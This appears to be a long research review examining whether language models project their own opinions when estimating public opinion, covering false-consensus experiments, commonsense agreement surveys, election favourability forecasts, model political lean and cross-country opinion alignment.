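A useful control would be to attribute the inserted answer to another student. If the estimate moved just as far, it would not matter that the answer appeared to be the model's own. Some evidence from a different task suggests that it does matter. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models became more confident in an earlier answer when they could see it, but not when the researchers presented it as another model's answer. That experiment measured the models' confidence that an answer was correct, not how many others they expected to agree with it.

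Choi and colleagues ran a version with freely chosen options, which they describe in a footnote and an appendix. It covers the four combinations in which the characters didn't all choose the same option.

| Model and story | Characters choosing each option | Gap with free choices | Gap with assigned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, space programme | 9 for a cutback, 31 against | 20.0 | 20.0 |
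| LLaMA 2, space programme | 31 for a cutback, 9 against | 20.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, traffic ticket | 20 pay, 20 contest | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral, term paper | 37 individual, 3 team | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The researchers say this confirms that the effect also occurs with free choices. The gap was significant in two of the four cases, both in the space story. In all four cases it was close to the gap for assigned answers, so it made little difference whether the model or the researchers had written the choice. The free choices also remained in the conversation while the model made its estimate. The test therefore can't separate the influence of an opinion the model would express in any conversation from the influence of the words just above the question.

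### Do the models overestimate agreement?

Choi and colleagues compared the two sets of estimates only with each other, not with actual shares, so the gaps can't show whether the models overestimate agreement. The Stanford students' choices allow a rough check. The table covers the 12 combinations in which a model always made the same free choice. It shows the share of peers the model expected to agree when that choice was also the assigned answer.

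| The model's free choice | Students who chose it in 1977 | Agreement that the models expected |
|---|---|---|
| Work individually | 80% | GPT-4 60.0%, Claude 60.0%, LLaMA 2 60.3% |
| Sign the release | 66% | GPT-4 60.3%, LLaMA 2 70.0% |
| Vote against a cutback | 60% | Mixtral 60.4% |
| Contest the ticket | 54% | GPT-4 40.0%, LLaMA 2 30.0%, Mixtral 43.5% |
| Vote for a cutback | 40% | Claude 60.0% |
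| Refuse to sign | 34% | Claude 64.5%, Mixtral 64.2% |

The models underestimated agreement in 7 of the 12 cases, and their average error was about −2 points. Their three large overestimates, of 20 to 31 points, were all for choices that only a minority of students made. Projection would produce larger errors for unpopular choices, but so would answering about 60% to every question. The models did stay near the middle of the scale, with at least 98% of each model's estimates across both of the paper's studies falling between 20% and 80%. The traffic story is also evidence against projection, since three models always chose to contest the ticket but estimated that most of their peers would pay it.

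This comparison is crude because the actual shares come from 80 students per story at one American university in 1977. Half of the characters were Korean, and today's students might choose differently.

### Adding reasons and asking for reasoning

In a second study, Choi and colleagues tried to strengthen or weaken the effect by changing the prompt. Some prompts added a short paragraph after the assigned answer that gave reasons for that answer, gave reasons for the opposite answer, or described unicorns travelling to an ice cream party. Each model had written the reasons itself. Other prompts asked the model to reason about its estimate. In the step-by-step version, it gave an estimate, thought the question through and estimated again. In the reflection version, it reasoned first, then reread and revised its reasoning before giving a final estimate. These are the gaps for the supermarket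 story.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned answer only | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Supporting reasons | 20.0 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 47.9 |
| Opposing reasons | −9.5 | −29.5 | −3.3 | −33.0 |
| Irrelevant paragraph | 19.5 | 27.7 | 37.0 (doubtful) | 40.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8.0 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 14.6 |
| Reflection | 24.5 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 46.6 |

In the story about signing a release, opposing reasons reversed the gap in all four models. Choi and colleagues conclude that such reasons can reduce the effect, but a gap of −29.5 points is larger in magnitude than one of 25.5. In this condition, the conversation contained the answer "Sign release" followed by a paragraph explaining why the character had not signed. The models' estimates leaned towards the opinion in the paragraph, which was longer and came later. Across all four stories, opposing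 reasons reversed the gap in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and story and left it at exactly zero in another 7. The clearest exception was Mixtral in the term-paper story, where the gap grew from 0.9 to 27.3 points.

Supporting reasons increased the gap in 10 of the 16 combinations and reduced it in 4. The content of the reasons may not have mattered much for GPT-4, because the paragraph about unicorns had almost the same effect. In the traffic story, both kinds of paragraph raised its gap from 2.5 to 10.0 points. In the term-paper story, the unicorn paragraph reduced Claude's gap from 20.0 to zero. LLaMA 2's gap of 37.0 is probably an error, because in the paper's own test it did not differ significantly from the gap of 1.0 without the paragraph.

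The researchers expected more reasoning to weaken the effect because they thought it came from quick, intuitive judgement. The gap did shrink for Claude in the supermarket story and for LLaMA 2 in the space story, where step-by-step reasoning reduced it from 17.8 to 2.1 points. But reflection almost tripled GPT-4's gap in the supermarket story and raised LLaMA 2's gap in the traffic story from 0 to 21.1. With Claude, reflection produced the largest reversals in the paper, to −40.0 in the term-paper story and −48.8 in the traffic story. The negative gap in the traffic story means that Claude's estimate of how many people would pay the fine was lower after the answer "pay" than after the answer "contest".

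The paper reports that step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4's gap in the space story from 20.0 to 0.3, but this apparent success is unreliable because the two conditions showed no significant difference in the accompanying test. Even a real drop to zero wouldn't show that the estimates had become more accurate.

### When agents underestimate their own side

An opinion in the prompt doesn't always raise a model's estimate of how many people share it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others support it. Each of the study's 100 scenarios, such as a neighbourhood association's plan to phase out petrol-powered leaf blowers, had 20 agents run by the same model. Before a group discussion, the prompts gave 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy and the other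 4 agents reasons to support it. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of the opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public.

After the discussion, YS privately asked opponents in three of the eight models what percentage of the group opposed the policy. The correct answer was 80%. GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was 66%, GPT-4o's was 49% and Kimi-K2.7's was 42%. Kimi's figure is doubtful because the study also reports that only 0.1% of its agents gave an estimate below 50%, which would make an average of 42% impossible.

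All three models underestimated how many others shared their assigned opinion, whereas projection would lead them to overestimate it. However, the agents could not observe the actual share. They had seen a discussion with few objections, and the standard prompt had also told the opponents that other people seemed to support the policy. About 36% of GPT-4o-mini's opponents objected in public, and they made up roughly 29% of the whole group. An agent that believed every public statement would have estimated opposition at about 29%, but these agents estimated it at 66%.

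The opponents' estimates were well above what they had seen. They may have recognised that people hide unpopular opinions, or projected their own opposition onto the others. Estimates from the four supporters could help distinguish these explanations, because they watched the same discussion but held the opposite view. If supporters gave much lower estimates than opponents, that would be a false consensus effect even though the opponents underestimated their own numbers, as in the Stanford term-paper story. However, YS reports only the opponents' estimates.

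YS argues that the discussion, not the prompt, led the agents to misjudge the group. When the prompt no longer mentioned other people's apparent support, public conformity fell by only about 3 points on average. But the study doesn't report the agents' private estimates with the changed prompt, so it's unclear how much of the underestimate came from the prompt.

Simulated students also show pluralistic ignorance in a survey designed for people. They rate others as different from themselves, though by less than real students did. In the early 1990s, Princeton students rated the average student as more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves, by 1.71 points on an 11-point scale. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey with models in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* and found a median difference of 0.63 points.

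### Are there results for newer models?

No one appears to have published a figure for the false consensus gap in any model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that recreates 12 classic experiments, including the Stanford stories, questionnaire and sandwich-board request. It runs them on ten models, including GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The simulated participants choose their own answers, so the benchmark avoids the main weakness of the 2024 test.

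The published scores, however, combine the false consensus study with three experiments on other biases. Each score estimates the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion. In the later paper by Liu, Shang and colleagues, the combined score ranged from 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model and how the prompt described the participant. A model could get the same score by reproducing the false consensus effect and failing on another bias, or the other way round.

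The benchmark's questionnaire could be a better test than the stories. In it, each simulated participant describes themselves on 35 items and estimates how many college students would give the same answer. If researchers also had the actual share of college students who give each answer, they could apply Krueger and Clement's method to models.

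## How often does a model think that most people agree with it?

In the Stanford stories, researchers had to assign opinions to the models. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) instead asked models for their own opinions in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, which compared 35 models with 2,046 people on 4,407 short statements. They published the final version in 2026 as *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. The models and people said whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would, and the models answered the two questions in separate conversations. The study was designed to measure common sense, not projection, but its scores can be used to calculate how often models wrongly said that most people agreed with them.

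### Consensus and awareness

The statements range from simple facts, such as "A ball is round", to aphorisms and claims from news reports and American campaign emails. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rated 50 random statements, and an average of 23 people rated each statement. The majority view of a statement is "agree" if at least half of its raters said they agreed with it, and "disagree" otherwise. For the models, the researchers used whichever of "yes" and "no" was more probable.

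A model's consensus score is the percentage of statements on which its own opinion matches the majority view. Its awareness score is the percentage on which it correctly predicts the majority view. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus disagreed, which lowered its consensus score, but it correctly predicted that most people would agree, which raised its awareness score. GPT-3.5 agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", as did 19 of 22 people, but it wrongly predicted that most people would not.

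On average, a model predicted that most people would share its view on about 90% of the statements. It either agreed with the statement and predicted that most people would agree, or disagreed and predicted that most people would disagree. Its own answer differed from its prediction on only about 10% of the statements.

### How many majorities do models wrongly claim?

A model that places the majority on its own side is right whenever it holds the majority view. To see how often it must be wrong, take some illustrative figures. Suppose a model judges 1,000 statements, holds the minority view on 200 of them, and gives different answers to the two questions on 100. Even if all 100 of these fall among the 200 minority views, another 100 remain on which the model is in the minority but predicts that most people agree with it. It therefore wrongly claims the majority for at least half of its minority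 views. In general, this share is at least

1 − (rate of differing answers / rate of minority views).

The real scores give a higher minimum. The 35 models had an average consensus score of 71.3%, so the average model held the minority view on 28.7% of the statements. With differing answers on 10% of all the statements, the minimum is 1 − 10/28.7, or 65%.

The awareness scores make it possible to replace this minimum with an estimate. When a model's two answers match, they are either both in line with the majority view or both against it. When they differ, exactly one of them is against it. Adding the rate of minority views to the rate of wrong predictions therefore counts every wrongly claimed majority twice and every pair of differing answers once, which gives

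wrongly claimed majorities = ½ × (minority views + wrong predictions − differing answers).

The average awareness score was 72.8%, so predictions were wrong on 27.2% of the statements. The result is ½ × (28.7 + 27.2 − 10), or about 23% of all statements. The other combinations can be calculated from the same scores.

| The average model's own opinion | Predicts the majority view correctly | Predicts it wrongly | Total |
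|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 67% | 4% | 71% |
| Minority view | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Total | 73% | 27% | 100% |

The average model predicted that most people agreed with it on 90% of the statements, but most people did on only 71%. When its view was in the minority, it wrongly predicted majority agreement about 80% of the time. About 84% of its wrong predictions erred towards its own opinion. Projection would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes.

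The average includes some very weak models. Flan-T5-Small, with only 80 million parameters, had a consensus score of 34.4%, lower than tossing a coin would give. The next table therefore shows some of the stronger models. Nguyen and colleagues give the 10% only as an average, so the last two columns assume it applies to each model.

| Model | Minority views | Wrong predictions | Minority views with a wrongly claimed majority: minimum | Estimate |
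|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 19.3% | 16.0% | 48% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 22.0% | 16.7% | 55% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 26.6% | 22.6% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 27.5% | 22.1% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 20.4% | 64% | 69% |

The estimates don't depend heavily on that assumption. If GPT-5's answers differed on 20% of the statements instead of 10%, it would still have wrongly claimed majority support for about half of its minority views.

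OpenAI's newer models also seem better at identifying when they are in the minority. The awareness score minus the consensus score, a measure that doesn't rely on the 10%, was −2.9 points for GPT-3.5, 1.6 and 5.3 for two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, 5.4 for GPT-4o and 7.7 for GPT-5. This means that when a model's two answers differed, its prediction was usually wrong for GPT-3.5 and usually right for GPT-5. GPT-5 identified at least 27% of its minority views. However, the trend covers only five models from one company, and GPT-5 also held more minority views than GPT-3.5 did.

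### Do people's answers differ more often?

We can't tell whether the 10% is unusual without knowing how often people's two answers differ, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report an overall rate. Their laboratory, CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the original survey in *commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*, which lists the four possible pairs of answers but not how often people gave each one.

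For some individual statements, we can work out the minimum share of people whose own answer differed from the one they expected most others to give. Of the people who judged "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed and 100% expected most others to agree, so the two answers differed for the 11% who disagreed. For the statement about experience and running a country, 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected most others to, so the answers differed for at least 2 of the 22, or 9%. Both figures are close to the models' average, but the true rate could be higher, and two examples are weak evidence about 4,407 statements.

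How often people wrongly think that most others agree with them depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how often their own view differs from their prediction of the majority view. Nguyen and colleagues combine each person's consensus and awareness scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. The median combined score was 79.4%, and most people's two scores were similar. A typical person therefore held the minority view on about 21% of the statements and predicted the majority view wrongly on about 21%. If this person's own view differed from their prediction on 10% of the statements, they would have wrongly thought that most people shared about 76% of their minority views, nearly as high a rate as the average model's. If the two differed on 25% of the statements, the rate would be only about 39%. Nguyen and colleagues have published the data, so other researchers could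 calculate the human rate without a new survey.

The comparison would still not be exact, because people answered both questions while looking at the same statement, but the models answered them in separate conversations. People who have just given their own opinion might repeat it when asked what most people think, or they might notice the contrast between the questions and look for a difference between their own view and the majority's.

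People's errors also vary by topic, and sometimes people wrongly expect others to disagree with them. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* compares the percentage of people who agreed with statements on each topic with the percentage who thought others would agree. The two were almost equal for technical topics, but for religion more people expected agreement than agreed themselves. CSSLab describes this as overestimating others' beliefs. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because if 60% of people agree with a statement, everyone should answer that most people agree. It does show that some people who rejected religious statements expected most others to accept them, which is the opposite of projection.

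### Reading both questions as "is this true?"

A model's two answers can match even if its own opinion doesn't influence its prediction. If it treats both questions as asking whether the statement is true, it will give the same answer to both. This produces the right prediction for "A ball is round", but if most people hold a mistaken belief that the model rejects, the model will wrongly predict that most people reject it too.

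For many of the statements, whether a model agrees is hard to separate from whether it thinks most people agree. To decide whether it agrees that "People open a window when they feel hot", for example, a model has to consider what other people do.

GPT-4o's explanations suggest that when it is asked whether most people would agree with a statement, it sometimes assesses the statement itself. One statement was that the spread of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, affects how efficiently states can distribute tax money. GPT-4o answered "yes" in one case, explaining that charter schools draw public funding away from traditional schools, which is an argument for the statement rather than evidence of what people think about it. In another case it answered "no" because opinions vary with people's politics and experience.

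These explanations come after the "yes" or "no", so they don't reliably show how the model reached its answer. Asked whether one must discard the prejudice that truth has to be tangible, GPT-4o once answered "no" and then explained that it tended to agree. When the researchers told it to explain first, it never answered "no" in 100 attempts.

The two answers may also share a source. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) presents a mathematical model of how people answer such pairs of questions. In it, a person's belief does not directly affect their prediction, but both depend on private information the person has received. A language model's training data could play the same role if text that makes a claim seem true also makes it seem popular. A tendency to answer "yes", or to answer "no", would also make the answers match.

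### How reliable is the majority view?

Sampling error in the survey may explain some of the wrongly claimed majorities. If 55% of a population agrees with a statement, there is about a 31% chance that most of a random panel of 23 people will disagree with it. A model that agreed with the statement and correctly predicted that most people do would then be counted as holding a minority opinion and wrongly claiming a majority. This could inflate the estimate of 80%, because people were almost evenly divided on many statements. On "Eighty percent of success is showing up", the majority would have changed if two of the 21 raters had answered differently.

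The phrase "most people" is also ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues left its meaning to the respondents, but scored the predictions against a panel made up almost entirely of Americans. Half of the panel were Democrats, 26% were Republicans, and about 62% had at least a four-year degree. A model could be right about Americans in general, or about people worldwide, and still be wrong about the panel.

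Because the answers are only "yes" or "no", the results show how often predictions were wrong but not by how much, so they can't provide a projection weight.

Few of the statements are about contested political views. News reports and campaign emails supplied 958 of them (22%), but these include claims that few people would reject, such as "We should support freedom transparency and accountability in our elections". On some of the more divisive statements, models did distinguish their own opinions from the majority's. The two answers differed for 14 of the 35 models on supporting abortion and a woman's right to choose, and for 14 on offering illegal immigrants a path to citizenship. Each is four times the average rate, but both statements come from a list of the 25 with the most differing answers, 15 of which are aphorisms. The list doesn't show whether the models correctly predicted the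 majority's opinion.

The scores also depend on the prompt. In one test, the researchers told three models that they were independent survey participants and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear. GPT-4o's combined score rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 76.8% to 63.7%. All the models except GPT-5 (August 2025) date from mid-2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current models.

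### Other paired questions

In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers describe a situation in which an observer can report something, then ask a model what the observer should do, whether people would report it, and whether "you" would. This design could help with the problem of matching answers, because when a model's moral judgement differs from its own decision, researchers can check which one its prediction about people follows. To identify projection, they would also need to know how often people do report in such situations.

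Liu and colleagues recreated a campus drinking survey. One version, originally given to 242 students, varies whether participants rate themselves or the average student first. In a simulation, this could show whether giving an opinion changes the estimate that follows, although the opinion would be the simulated student's rather than the model's own. The ratings of the average student measure comfort with drinking, so they can't be converted directly into an estimate of how many students share a view.

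## How accurately do models estimate opinion across countries and groups?

Researchers have also asked models to estimate the percentage of people who hold an opinion, both among American voters and in more than a hundred countries. Most of these studies measure only the size of the errors, but some also show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Harris and Trump in 2024

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Sarah Cen and colleagues put the same questions to a set of language models almost every day. Among other things, they asked the models to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, and what percentage would say the same of Donald Trump. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared these predictions from nine model configurations with five polls from July to October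 2024.

All nine models overestimated Harris's favourability on average. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave estimates well above 80%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro with internet access came closest to the polls. The error persisted in seven-day averages, so a few unusual days can't have caused it. Internet access did not consistently reduce the error.

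Individual answers could still be too low. In September 2024, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably, a few points below the polling average. Some models refused to make predictions, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump. The models that gave figures may be more overconfident than those that refused.

For Trump, the errors were smaller and had no consistent direction. The estimates were typically 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls but above the other three, including 10 to 15 points above the ABC News/Ipsos poll. The models' average estimates were all within about 10 points of each other, so the direction of the error depended mostly on the choice of poll. The models had to predict voters' answers, but three of the five polls sampled all adults. This mismatch might explain an error of a few points, but not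 an estimate above 80%.

These results look like projection by models that prefer Harris, but Parikh and colleagues warn that they measured what the models say about voters, not the models' own preferences. There is also reason to doubt this explanation because a single projection weight can't account for the estimates for both candidates. Suppose 47% of voters viewed Harris favourably and GPT-4o did too. To reach an estimate of 80%, it would need a projection weight of about 0.62, since 0.38 × 47% + 0.62 × 100% = 80%. If GPT-4o viewed Trump unfavourably and 45% of voters viewed him favourably, the same weight would give an estimate of 0.38 × 45%, or 17%. None of the models gave an estimate nearly that low.

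These errors could arise if models give more weight to their own opinions when they know less about the public's. By Dawes's reasoning, people should also rely more on their own answer when they have little other evidence. Trump had dominated American news for a decade, while Harris became the candidate only months before the election. Parikh and colleagues suggest that this difference in coverage may explain the errors without any projection, because a model with little polling data on Harris has to extrapolate from the rest of its training text. The dataset's question about Joe Biden could help to separate these explanations. If the models estimated his favourability accurately, the problem would seem to be a lack of data about Harris rather than a general pull towards Democrats.

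### The models' own political lean

Many studies have found that chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. They converted each set of answers into a position on a single scale, where strong Democrats average −3 and strong Republicans +4.2. Every model was on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was among the most liberal models, further left than the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was among the most conservative, but still to the left of the average woman in the survey.

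The prompt told the models to pretend to be a US voter, so their answers might describe a typical voter instead of the model's own opinion. However, the role does not fully explain the lean. When the researchers removed the instruction, the new answers agreed with the originals as closely as when they only reworded it. In both cases, the average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all answers match, was about 0.7. Several models refused to take positions when told to answer "as an LLM", but those that did answer gave broadly similar responses.

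Much of the models' leftward lean seems to come from the later stages of training. In three model families, the versions trained only to predict text were mostly near the political centre, while the versions trained further to follow instructions were between 1.0 and 3.4 points further left.

A model's overall political lean is a poor guide to its opinion on a particular question. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, but on gun control, immigration and taxes most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing.

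The lean also depends on the questionnaire. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to questions from Smartvote, a Swiss online tool that matches voters with candidates, with their votes on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. On Smartvote, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. Across eight leading models, the average correlation between how far right a party was and how much the model agreed with it was −0.77. On the referendums it was +0.34, and most of the models agreed most often with a centrist party. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its votes in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

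Some of the votes may not express opinions. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, whether they were progressive or conservative. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 47, including 12 of the 13 closest contests. A model could do this by recalling or predicting the results. Its vote would then be closer to a population estimate than to a stated opinion. Some models' answers also varied with the language used. Mistral's were consistent across Switzerland's four national languages only half the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

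A test of projection needs a model's own opinion and its estimate of public opinion on the same question. GPT-4o was among the most liberal models in the American survey and among those that most overestimated Harris's favourability, but the survey covered policies and the polls covered a candidate. Aldahoul and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate public opinion, and Parikh and colleagues did not ask for the models' own views. The study of common-sense statements collected both from the same models, but only as yes or no answers.

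### Naming a country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They built a dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,203 questions in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. It includes the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's models, using the probabilities it assigned to each answer.

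When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country did not have this effect.

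A closer match on average could still hide large errors on individual questions. About 31% of Russians and a similar share of Americans said sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. With no country in the prompt, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and gave the highest probability to "Depends on the situation". When asked how someone from Russia would respond, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose "acceptable".

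The model's figure for Russia was 43 points too high, whereas projection would have pulled it down from the actual 31% towards 0.8%. More Russians chose "acceptable" than "unacceptable", so the model wasn't exaggerating the most common Russian answer either. Its written explanation referred to conservative views, traditional families and Orthodox Christianity, which suggests a national stereotype. The model's figures are answer probabilities for one imagined Russian, so they may overstate the percentages it would have written if asked.

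Newer tests do ask for percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* tested models up to GPT-5 on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. It uses a scale like OpinionQA's, where 1 is a perfect match. With no country in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. As with Mongolia, such rankings depend partly on how evenly a country's answers are spread.

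The researchers also translated the prompts, taking the questions from the survey's official questionnaires. The table shows the scores for China and Germany, for GPT-5 and averaged over all eight models.

| Prompt | China, all models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, all models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Chinese or German, no country | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
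| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Chinese or German, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

Translating the prompt improved the match in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and type of prompt, whereas Durmus and colleagues found no such benefit. The two studies used different models, translations and ways of collecting answers, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. On average, translating the prompt helped about as much as naming the country. For GPT-5, naming the country helped much more, and translating the prompt as well added almost nothing. This suggests that GPT-5 already had the relevant information and only needed the prompt to specify the population.

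Accuracy varies by region even when models have detailed information about the people they simulate. Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias*, gave small open models the demographic details of individual World Values Survey respondents and asked for each respondent's answers to yes-or-no questions. The models were right 68% of the time for Europeans and 54% of the time for people from the Middle East.

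These scores don't measure whether the errors lean towards the models' own opinions. A model that attributed its own opinion to every country would score best in countries that agree with it, but so would a model trained on more text about those countries than about others.

### What people think other people believe

Models can also estimate second-order beliefs. In a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries, respondents said whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and estimated how many others in their country would. Worldwide, 69% were willing to give, but people thought only 43% were. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested whether four models could predict people's estimate in each country.

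The 69% is an actual share, and the 43% is people's estimate of that share. The models had to predict how people misjudge each other, so a model that answered 69% would fail the task despite being right about support for climate action. The study therefore does not test whether models know how many people support climate action. In fact, some of the prompts included that figure.

The table shows how far the models' predictions were from the survey on average, in percentage points. Its last column gives the predicted gap between actual and perceived willingness when the prompt also included data on age, education, religion, income and climate. In the survey, this gap averaged 28.7 points across the countries.

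| Model | Error with country name only | Error with name and actual willingness | Predicted gap with all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

Given all the country data, Claude had an error of 4.6 points on test countries, and its predicted gaps had a correlation of 0.77 with the real ones. An ordinary regression using the same data was almost as accurate, with an error of 4.8 points, but it first had to be fitted to survey results from other countries.

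When given only a country's name, Claude was wrong by 7.6 points, and giving the worldwide average for every country would probably have done at least as well. The regression explained about 59% of the variation between countries, which implies an error of about 7 points for that method if the regression's errors follow a bell curve. Claude did still have to know roughly what the average was.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini almost always erred in the same direction. GPT-4o mini's predicted gap was 13.3 points too small on average, and its average error regardless of direction was 13.2 points on the test countries. These numbers would differ more if many overestimates and underestimates had cancelled out, so the model must have overestimated perceived support in nearly every country. The same reasoning applies to Gemini. Claude's errors were more mixed.

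GPT-4o mini's error in estimating perceived support grew from 9.0 to 13.8 points when the prompt included the actual level of willingness, which suggests that its estimates stayed too close to the number in the prompt. Choi and colleagues found something similar when they inserted an answer into the conversation. A model that favoured climate action and projected this opinion would also overestimate perceived support, but a model doesn't need an opinion of its own to make either error.

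Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models capture social projection among people, combined with a general tendency to underestimate others. Their evidence is that people perceive more support in countries where more people are willing to contribute, and that the models' predictions follow this pattern. But people in those countries also have more supporters around them, so they could perceive more support without projecting their own views. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare willing and unwilling people within the same country.

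The models may also have seen the survey results, which came out in early 2024, before the training cutoffs of three of the four models. When the researchers swapped country names but kept the other data in the prompt the same, the errors hardly changed, so the models were probably using that data. They may still have relied on memory when the prompt gave only a country's name. As in the studies of national opinion, errors tended to be larger for poorer countries and those with less internet access.

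### Parties and smaller groups

A model can estimate overall support within a country fairly well while misjudging support among groups in that country. For their unfinished draft *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave models the profiles of more than 17,000 Americans from a 2021 survey and asked how each person would answer 30 policy questions. They then compared the totals of the simulated answers with the survey results. The table shows the median error, in percentage points, over the 30 questions for five of the models.

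| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Errors for opposing parties can cancel out in the estimate for the whole population. Suppose 75% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equally large. A model that estimates 95% and 25% is wrong by 20 points about each party but gets the overall figure of 60% right. This may be why Gemini 3 Flash had one of the smallest errors for the whole population and one of the largest for Republicans.

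All 31 model versions in the comparison had larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. The researchers attribute the errors to stereotypes, because the models relied heavily on each person's party and used other characteristics much less accurately. They estimate that 26 of 27 models made simulated Republicans more conservative than real ones and the gap between the parties too wide.

This is poor evidence for projection. If left-leaning models projected their own opinions onto everyone, simulated Republicans would be too liberal, but they were too conservative, just as the imagined Russian was too disapproving. Projection and stereotyping are harder to separate for Democrats, because either would lead a left-leaning model to make them too liberal. A test on Republicans, or on any group that disagrees with the model, is therefore more informative.

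Shor and colleagues also report that accuracy falls sharply for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Their detailed results for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.0 points for White Republicans, so it depended more on party than on how rare the group was. But the model correctly predicted which side the majority took on only half of the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for White Republicans. The survey included just 121 Black Republicans, so the actual shares for that group are uncertain by several points.

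The order of the details in a profile can matter as much as their content. In another test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers shuffled the order of the details in 200 people's profiles 100 times. Estimated support on one abortion question ranged from 21% to 41%. A gap of a few points between a model's estimate and a survey could therefore easily disappear or reverse under a different prompt.

### Adding survey data

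Stereotypes matter less if a system can learn from people's actual answers. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) used the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, but most people answered only some of the questions, and most questions appeared in only one or two years.

The system uses a small language model, Alpaca-7B, to convert the wording of each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. It does not ask the model for an opinion or an estimate. From the survey answers, the system also learns a list of numbers for each respondent and another for each year. It combines the three lists to predict the probability that a respondent would agree with a question in a given year. It then averages these predictions over respondents, with weights that correct for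 unequal sampling, to estimate agreement in the whole population.

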